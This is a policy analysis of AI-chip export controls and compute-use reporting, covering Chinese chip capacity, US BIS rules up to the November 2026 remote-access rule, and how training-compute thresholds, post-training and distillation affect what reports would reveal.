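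In China this is well under way, at least by number of chips. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and four other Chinese companies together had 19% of the market. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the combined Chinese share above half.

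Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's number, but that their combined computing power will equal that of only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies can't yet make in large quantities. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

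That 4% is far too little for China to match the American companies at the frontier, but it is enough to train models above 10^26 operations on its own chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. But 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill 17 clusters of the size in the 58-day example. Half of the chips are designed for one stage of inference, and Huawei's software gets less out of its hardware than Nvidia's does, but even if only a quarter of the capacity went to training, it would fill four such clusters. A threat to withhold American chips is therefore unlikely to make China report those runs.

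Chinese companies still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that this will last for at least the next few years. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have used advanced US chips in third countries to train their language models. This demand gives the supplier some leverage over individual Chinese companies, even if it has little over the Chinese state.

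US leverage over buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia depends on whether Huawei would supply those that refused to report to Washington. Chinese customers buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand at home and have little to export. Replacing Nvidia chips may also mean rewriting software and retraining engineers. But a shipment equivalent to 50,000 H100s would take only about 6% of Huawei's annual output. Beijing could send that much to one favored country, though it couldn't supply every buyer that objected to American terms.

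Smuggling is another source of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the view of US chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, partly because smuggling through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore is reportedly widespread. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could close a gap of millions of chips. Smuggling therefore seems unlikely to supply enough chips to compete at the frontier, but it could supply enough to reach the threshold, since 100,000 H100s would be enough for two 58-day runs at once.

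The best argument that the leverage would last is that buyers still want the next generation of chips. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one. A data center usually has a fixed supply of electricity, so by that figure an owner who can't buy Rubin chips gets less than a fifth of the computing power that a competitor gets from the same supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In September 2024, Belfield judged that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, and that still looks right for competitive cloud services.

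A recipient also has to believe that it will get the chips if it reports honestly. The US government uses the same supply to bargain for other things. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and *Sovereign by necessity?* predicts that countries that depend on American AI will face demands about their purchasing and their cooperation with China. If a recipient thinks it may be cut off over one of these other demands, it has less to gain from reporting and more reason to look for another supplier.

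### Responding to a late or false report

Cancelling a chip order is the heaviest sanction, and it would be hard to use for a small offense. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, an order for 50,000 chips is worth $2 billion to the seller. No government is likely to cancel that order because a report was a week late, and the buyer knows this.

Egan and Heim draw a lesson from US banking, where regulators did not enforce the rules requiring banks to report certain transactions from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply. The sum was small for a large bank, so the fact that regulators had begun imposing penalties seems to have mattered more than the amount. Evasion also increased, as customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

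The chip proposals say little about intermediate penalties. Belfield would halt a run that the developer had not notified and would adjust sanctions to the culpability of the developer and the data center. O'Keefe mentions the risk of expulsion. A supplier would need something in between, perhaps along these lines:

- If a report is late, the supplier sends a reminder, allows a short grace period and then holds the next shipment until the report arrives.
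- If the figures are inconsistent, the recipient corrects them and provides its records. There is no penalty for an honest disagreement, for example over whether utilization was 30% or 50%.
- If the recipient is repeatedly late or refuses to provide records, it has to report more often, accept an outside audit and make do with fewer chips.
- If it knowingly files a false report or hides a run, the supplier ends sales, support and re-export permission for the whole corporate group, and cloud companies stop serving it.

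The last step works only if other suppliers join in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that governments tell one another about the licenses they deny, so that a buyer refused by one country could not simply apply to the next.

Delivering the chips in installments would make the milder steps more credible. For example, the supplier could ship the 50,000 H100s in five lots of 10,000 and release each later lot only after receiving a satisfactory half-yearly report.

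| Chips delivered | Days needed for 10^26 operations | Share of the order still withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 290 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 145 | 60% |
| 30,000 | 96 | 40% |
| 40,000 | 72 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 58 | None |

If the buyer starts a run on the first lot and never reports, the supplier will notice the missing return more than three months before the run can finish. With 20,000 chips, the buyer could start and finish a run between two returns. Quarterly returns would prevent this for up to 30,000 chips. Beyond that, the supplier would need monthly returns or advance notice. The supplier's leverage also shrinks with every lot, and after the last one it depends on the buyer wanting to place another order.

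Installments also disadvantage honest buyers. With half-yearly lots, the last chips arrive two years after the first, when Nvidia will be selling better ones. Monthly reports would let the supplier deliver the whole order in four months, but would require more paperwork. A supplier could also borrow from the conditional export cap and allow recipients with a good reporting record to place larger orders, delivered in fewer lots.

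Recipients that break the rules need a way to regain access to chips. Under Belfield's agreement, members can reassess a state once it complies. A recipient that has lost its supply permanently has nothing more to lose by hiding its training runs, and it has a strong reason to buy from Huawei or smugglers.

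## Do export rules already require reports on compute use?

US export rules already require some chip sellers and data centers to report to the government, mostly to help officials find out where chips are and which companies can use them. No published export rule in force requires anyone to give notice of a training run, although licenses for two buyers in the Gulf contain reporting terms that the government has not released.

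| Rule or approval | Status | Who has to report or find out | About what | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced, now rescinded | Approved data-center companies, exporters | Shipments, security, foreign ties | Only through a control on exporting model weights |
| Gulf approvals, November 2025 | Granted | Two buyers, G42 and Humain | Unpublished | Unknown |
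| China chip rule, January 2026 | Final rule | Exporters, Chinese buyers | Sales volumes, remote users | No notice |
| Tiered global draft, March 2026 | Withdrawn | Chip buyers, exporters | Varied with the size of the order | Never took effect |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force, open for comment | Data centers, exporters | Customers' headquarters, capacity, one type of use | No notice |

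### A cap of 50,000 H100s per country

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that put its whole allowance in one data center could have completed a 10^26-operation run in two months, like the cluster of the same size in the 58-day example. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, would not have counted toward the cap.

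A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", a recipient that BIS vets in advance so that its suppliers don't need a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this program to data centers a few months earlier with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, updated the program. An approved company from outside the allied group could have received about 5 billion TPP in each country through 2027, the equivalent of 320,000 H100s.

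Approved companies would have had to meet security standards, report regularly to BIS and admit inspectors. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, gives some of the details. Applicants had to describe their business with government or military organizations in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters had to mark shipments to approved companies with a special code in their electronic filings, which would have let officials compare each company's total deliveries with its allocation. BIS would also have published the names of approved companies. But a company could list its corporate address instead of the data center's, so the public would not always have known where the chips were.

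These duties cover who receives the chips and how well the recipients guard them. A company with its full 320,000 H100s in one country could have completed a 10^26-operation training run in about nine days, and a report on deliveries and security would not have revealed the run.

BIS also used the rule to control the weights of the most advanced "closed" models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to many countries would have required a license. BIS would have learned from the application that the model existed and roughly how much computing power its training had taken, but only after training, and only if the developer wanted to move the weights to another country.

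Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and US partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster point out that the November 2026 rule formally removed most of the earlier rule's text, including the control on model weights. That control was the only measure here that depended on a model's training compute.

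BIS replaced part of it with a warning. In a May 2025 policy statement, the agency told suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The warning covers training but doesn't require a report. A supplier would rarely know enough for it to apply, since an order for chips doesn't show what a customer's future model is for.

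### H200-class chips for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. This includes Nvidia's H200, which has about the same peak rate as an H100 but more and faster memory, so 50,000 H200s could complete the 58-day run in the same time or somewhat less.

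The Federal Register text of the rule lists several conditions an exporter must meet to qualify for this review. It must show that sales to China won't delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. The exporter also can't ship the chips to a military user or for a military purpose.

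The 50% cap requires a count of chips sold, which BIS can check against the exporter's sales records. But the cap does not limit what any one buyer can train. If a company ships 400,000 H200s to American customers, it may send 200,000 to China. If all of those chips are used for training, they are enough for four 58-day runs at once.

One condition does concern use after delivery. The "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the chips, must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to turn away customers on US restricted lists, but it wouldn't have to tell BIS what its other customers were training. BIS would also struggle to check how well the screening worked, because its officers can't inspect a data center in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

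An application for an individual license to export 50,000 chips already shows the quantity and the buyer, from which an official can work out that a large training run is possible. BIS could also require notice of such a run as a condition of the license.

### Unpublished terms in the Gulf

The Gulf approvals may come closest to a reporting condition on chip purchases. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on both companies meeting strict security and reporting requirements.

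A chip of this generation is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so each company's allowance is equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. A company that used its full allowance to train one model would reach 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Both buyers would have more than enough compute for a training-run notification to matter.

The department did not publish the requirements. US export-control law generally keeps license applications and their terms confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies must report their inventories, their customers, their large training runs, or all of these, or whether anyone checks the figures. The approvals show that two wealthy, state-backed buyers would accept some reporting in return for chips, which is better evidence than any proposal can offer.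 But they are weak evidence of whether those buyers would accept questions about their models.

### The tiered draft of March 2026

In March 2026, news organizations described a draft rule that would again have covered chip sales worldwide, with stricter conditions for larger orders. Small installations would have had light terms, while buyers of the largest would have needed assurances from their governments or had to invest in American data centers.

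The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month. The rule it issued in November restores the older license requirements for three groups of countries, adds five countries, and puts a separate control on data centers with certain customers. It has no worldwide tiers. Because the Gulf states are in one of the three groups, sales to them still need licenses, and BIS can still negotiate reporting terms with each buyer.

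### How renting came under chip controls

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could usually rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reasoned that nothing was exported if a customer used a distant machine without receiving the hardware, the software or controlled technology. It confirmed the opinion in 2014.

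The new rule keeps much of that reasoning and does not make renting computing power an export. It applies the license requirement to exports of the chips themselves, and whether a license is needed depends on whom the data center will serve. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption but does not abolish it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It is an "interim final rule", which applies at once but may be revised by BIS after public comments, due by January 19, 2027. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign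 Relations who had never seen another case of this. BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the licenses.

"Super Intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for all artificial intelligence, and an executive order told agencies to use it. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the rule are ordinary AI chips such as the H100. Readers outside the United States may mistakenly think the announcement's title refers only to machines that are smarter than people.

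### Who needs a license

A supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so renting through a subsidiary in Singapore does not avoid the requirement. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller.

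The rule also drops the usual exemption from US export rules for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. A server built in Europe around American chips is therefore covered, even if the chips make up little of its value.

As in the 2024 cloud proposal, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it can't avoid responsibility by declining to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters, data centers and foreign chip foundries to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The bureau will review license applications case by case.

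The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites. Each site supplies about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 22 million and the operator's supplier needs a license. Counting linked sites together is sensible for large training runs, because sites that can't exchange data quickly are much less useful for training one model.

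It is less clear how to add up computing power across customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s from the same data center, none uses more than 12 million TPP alone, but together they use almost 24 million. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main points companies should consider commenting on.

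### Ten years to reach 10^26 operations

At the rate assumed earlier, the 760 or so H100s that make up 12 million TPP perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The time they would need for a run at the 2023 order's threshold is:

10^26 operations ÷ (3 × 10^17 operations per second) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over ten years

No developer would train a model that way, because the chips would be obsolete long before training finished. Finishing in one year would take about 8,000 H100s, more than ten times the rule's limit. The 50,000-chip cluster is 66 times the limit.

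| H100s rented | TPP | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 760 | 12 million | About 3,800 |
| 8,000 | 126 million | About 360 |
| 50,000 | 790 million | 58 |

In a year, 760 H100s perform about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's notification threshold of 10^25. In under four days, they could train a biological model past the 2023 order's lower threshold for such models, 10^23 operations.

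BIS wanted to cover running models as well as training them. It explains that companies could use computing power on this scale to train or run advanced models that support military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage and weapons design. Answering questions with a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a limit on running models has to be much lower than a limit on the largest training runs.

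The limit also applies to computing capacity, while a training threshold applies to the total number of operations performed. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a month has access to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit of 12 million, and performs about 10^24 operations. If it rents 700 H100s for three years, it stays under the limit but performs about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, some 25 times as many. An official who knew only which customers had exceeded the limit would know little about how much training had taken place.

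A license could close this gap for the customers it covers. If a data center applies to supply 50,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS can ask what the company plans to train and require notice of each large run as a condition of approval. The rule lets BIS decide in each case whether to do this. Data centers would normally not have to apply to supply customers headquartered outside the listed countries, so BIS would have no occasion to ask about those customers' plans.

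### When a data center changes its customers

US export rules already treat a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the item stays where it is. The November rule builds on this by requiring a license if a data center starts to supply more than 12 million TPP to the listed companies. The data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get the license. Morrison Foerster says this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

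For example, a Norwegian data center might buy 2,000 H100s for European customers without any license under this control. The next year it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, which comes to 7.9 million TPP and still requires nothing. The customer then asks for 300 more, which would bring the total to 12.6 million, so the data center needs a license before it agrees.

To follow the rule, an operator has to keep a running record of each customer's headquarters, ultimate parent and the capacity it can use, which are several of the fields in a compute-use report. But the rule doesn't require the operator to send that record to BIS every six months. BIS would see it if the operator applied for a license or if an investigator asked for it. A chip supplier that wanted regular compute-use reports could ask for a copy of this record, along with the chip-hours used, with little extra work for an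 operator that already kept it properly.

This part of the rule is hard to enforce from a distance. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips, but a change of customer happens in the operator's contracts and software. BIS would have to learn of it from the operator, a competitor, an employee or the customer's own announcements. To encourage foreign governments to help, the rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements on chips and a lower status in the US export-control system.

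### The deadline for existing customers

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", so BIS would use their need for more chips as leverage over how they use the chips they already have.

The 90 days are long enough for a large training run. If a Chinese company had started a job on a rented 50,000-chip cluster on the day the rule took effect, it could have reached 10^26 operations on about January 16, a month before the deadline. Few data centers outside the United States and China were likely to have that much spare capacity for one such customer. Still, BIS would have learned of the run in November under a notice requirement, whereas the deadline lets the operator wait until February to apply.

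BIS's view of the earlier rentals is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about their legality significant but open to dispute. The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a good argument that renting was lawful, at least where no other restriction applied. An operator that is unsure may hesitate to describe its past customers in a license application, in case this leads to an investigation. BIS would probably get fuller answers if it said clearly how it intended to treat the earlier rentals.

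### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS judges that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) lists two conditions for the exemption: the customer must use the computing power exclusively for recommender systems, and reporting requirements must be met. Together, these amount to a small compute-use report on one declared use. An operator that wants to serve a Chinese online retailer without a license must be able to say how the retailer uses the chips.

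The operator has to know what kind of model its customer is working on, which billing records don't show. Knowing whether the chips are training or running a model is not enough, because companies also train recommender systems on large volumes of data about clicks and purchases, often on the same chips they use for language models. Some recommender systems now have a design similar to that of language models.

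The difficulty is greatest for a company that builds both recommender systems and language models, such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Suppose such a company rents 5,000 H100s in Southeast Asia, declares them for recommendations, and moves them to a language model at night. It would no longer qualify for the exemption, because the chips would not be used exclusively for recommendations, but its monthly bill could look the same. Reaching 10^26 operations on 5,000 chips would take about 580 days of full-time training, so this would be a poor way to hide a frontier run, but it could work well for training smaller models or running finished ones.

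### Monthly reports from exporters

The second main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips may end up with buyers who could not have got them directly. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

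Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that BIS receives reports. Stan says the American companies file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster gives a more precise account, in which the duty to report falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Nvidia would therefore file if it shipped chips directly to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, but if a server builder in Taiwan sent them on, the server builder would probably have to file.

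These monthly reports are the most frequent in any of the published rules here, and they would reach BIS well before a 58-day run ended. But an exporter usually knows only what it shipped, who bought it and where it went. It doesn't know which model the cloud company's customers are training, and it has no billing records to estimate how many operations they run. The reports can help BIS notice missing chips, which fits the concern about diversion, but they would be of little use for following a training run.

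A company that makes its own chips could easily include planned training runs in a monthly report. If Google sends its TPUs to its own data center in Singapore, for example, the same corporate group supplies the chips, runs the data center and may be training a model there. But the exemption is tied to the movement of chips, so once a site is full and deliveries stop, the company may have nothing more to report, even if the site then spends two months training a single model.

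The exemption also covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without that license, but the separate control on data centers still applies if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies there. The company then has to track those customers itself, because the exporter's monthly report covers the chips' delivery, not who rents them later.

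EconoTimes reports that since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. It also reports that officials were checking whether chips imported by the company Speedmatrix had later left lawfully. BIS could compare Malaysian permits with exporters' reports to find chips that arrived and then disappeared, but neither record would show how the chips were used in Malaysia.

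## What would a report reveal, and what would it miss?

Suppose a company with 50,000 H100s in Malaysia files an accurate training-run notification. Before the run begins, the government knows its size and dates, who is behind it and where the chips are. The government then has time to ask how the company will protect the model's weights, or to arrange for someone to test the model before its release.

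A chip register would list only each chip's owner and site. Three recipients with 50,000 H100s each would look the same on it, even though one may be using all its chips to train a single model, another may be training twenty small ones, and the third may only be answering customers' questions. If all three reported truthfully, an official could identify the first and compare its training run with those of other companies.

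Outsiders know little about AI training runs. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, with a 47-page technical report. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer, Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips it used for the main training run, the amount of data, or the number of chip-hours. A notification would have to include most of this information.

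When developers don't publish a model's training compute, researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI sometimes does this from the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests). When it tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so the true total could be above 10^26 if that estimate is off by the average factor.

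Even the trend among the largest runs is unclear. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run known to Epoch AI, though, is still that of xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the trend had continued, the largest runs would now take around 5 × 10^27. But Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A government that received truthful notices from all the large chip buyers would know whether growth had slowed or developers had just stopped publishing details of their runs.

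### Why operations predict capability, and how loosely

The number of operations is worth knowing because it gives an early idea of what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that when a model's design stays the same, training it with more operations reduces its error in predicting text by a fairly predictable amount. These regularities are known as scaling laws. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reason from them that more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

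None of these relationships is exact. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of those tasks even larger models did better again. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly while the prediction error falls smoothly. Risk also depends on other things, such as who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Its great practical advantage is that developers can estimate it before training starts.

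For a language model, the usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text the model trains on, and active weights are the weights it uses for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. These numbers give 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

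Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. To reach 10^26 operations in the main run, Moonshot would have needed 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used. If it used three times as many as Meta, which seems generous, the main run took about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. Later training would have had to take more than twice as many operations as the main run to bring the total to 10^26, so Kimi K3 is probably below that threshold.

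Yet Kimi K3 is one of the strongest models in the world. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reported in July that it ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and was slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. A supplier that required customers to report only training runs above 10^26 operations would probably not have heard about it.

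### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that may have. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the real number is certainly higher by now. Epoch AI puts two models on the list above 10^26 operations, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude estimate speculative. Grok 4 is also above 10^26.

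Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number of such models today is probably between three and 30, but developers publish too little for outsiders to count them.

The list also shows that a single threshold sorts models poorly by danger. It includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, while Epoch AI found no biology models of this size. With only a general threshold, a supplier would be notified about a video generator but not about a model trained on viral DNA. The 2023 order set a much lower threshold for biological models to address this.

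### The same capability for less compute

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

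This is the cost of running a finished model, including any profit the seller makes. It does not measure how many operations developers need for training. It matters here mainly because cheap answers let many more people use a capability, whether or not anyone reported the training run behind it.

For training, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year. He is far from certain of this. His 80% interval runs from twofold to 50-fold, and the estimates of pre-training progress that he collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. For a capability that first took 10^26 operations, his interval implies the following:

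| Yearly fall | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | H100s for a 58-day run after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 12,500 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 20 |

A supplier could notice an order for 12,500 chips, and perhaps one for 500 if it kept good records. An order for 20 would be harder to notice, because 20 chips fit into three ordinary servers.

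The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. According to Ho, experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that replacing an older type of language model with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. A company with 20 chips would then gain less from such improvements than one with 50,000. But no experiment went beyond 10^18 operations, and the pattern may be different at 10^25.

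The compute needed may fall faster for developers who only have to match what someone else has already achieved. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it falls about 60-fold a year for them, or 16-fold if one takes the median across capability levels. These are arguably the more relevant figures for a supplier because most foreign chip buyers are catching up, although the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights.

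DeepSeek's models are a recent example. Its V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the company's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a newer model that had not yet been post-trained performed about as well as V4-Pro while using at most 16 billion. By the formula above, each token of training took at most a third as many operations, though the total also depends on the number of tokens. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data.

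### Training after the main run

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text (pre-training), then improve it in further stages (post-training). One of these later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Those figures are now out of date. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Edelman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, pre-training alone would have taken about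 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An official who ranked the two models by training compute would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is the better model.

Edelman and colleagues expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5 again, so this reversal may not last. The amount of post-training is unlikely to shrink, though. To train a model to use a computer, the developer has to set up isolated environments, or sandboxes, for its attempts. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停* (许, 2026) reports Moonshot's figure of 51 million sandboxes created while training and testing Kimi K3. We can't convert this figure into a number of operations, because the sandboxes run on ordinary processors and may spend up to 98% of their time waiting for the model. Still, post-training on this scale almost certainly uses a meaningful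 amount of compute.

Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out how fast it is growing. Notices that listed post-training compute separately would help fill that gap.

### Copied and downloaded models

A developer can also save compute by training its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Both models are tiny by today's standards, so the savings for a current model could be quite different.

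A developer can make up for some of the effect of using less compute by sending millions of questions to someone else's stronger model and training its own model on the answers. The company that trained the stronger model may have reported its run to a different government, or to nobody. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses fewer operations ends up with a weaker model, but this assumes that the developer's methods stay the same.

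Downloadable models make this even easier. Suppose a recipient downloads Kimi K3 and trains it further for 29 days on 1,000 H100s. That adds about 10^24 operations, 1% of the 10^26 threshold. The recipient's compute-use report would show a modest job, but the resulting model may be better than the original at whatever the recipient trained it to do. Moonshot's license allows such changes, with some commercial conditions for large businesses.

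Post-training can also be done without American chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is about post-training all the weights of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware, which a reporting condition on American chip sales would not cover.

A supplier could close part of the gap by having the notice also ask which model the developer started from and which other models' outputs it trained on. These questions are quick to answer, but a developer would only see them if its run were large enough to require a notice.

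### Compute spent on answers

Many recent models can give a better answer by working on a question for longer. Because some of the performance of "reasoning" models such as o1 comes from compute used after training, Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate their training compute.

Two companies with the same trained model can have quite different capabilities, because one with 50,000 H100s can run many more copies, and let each of them work for longer, than one with 500. A training-run notification would not show this difference. A compute-use report would show that the first company did a lot of inference, but not whether it was answering schoolchildren's questions or searching for software vulnerabilities.

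Any reporting condition would miss inference run on consumer graphics cards, because people won't file reports for their gaming computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that fit on such a card are a year or less behind the frontier.

### What goes into the total

Developers also have to know which operations to count. Consider a made-up but realistic project:

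| Work | Operations | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final pre-training run | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Weight adjustments in reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Attempts generated for reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 0.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Failed runs | 1 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| Experiments | 8 × 10^25 | 1.82 × 10^26 |

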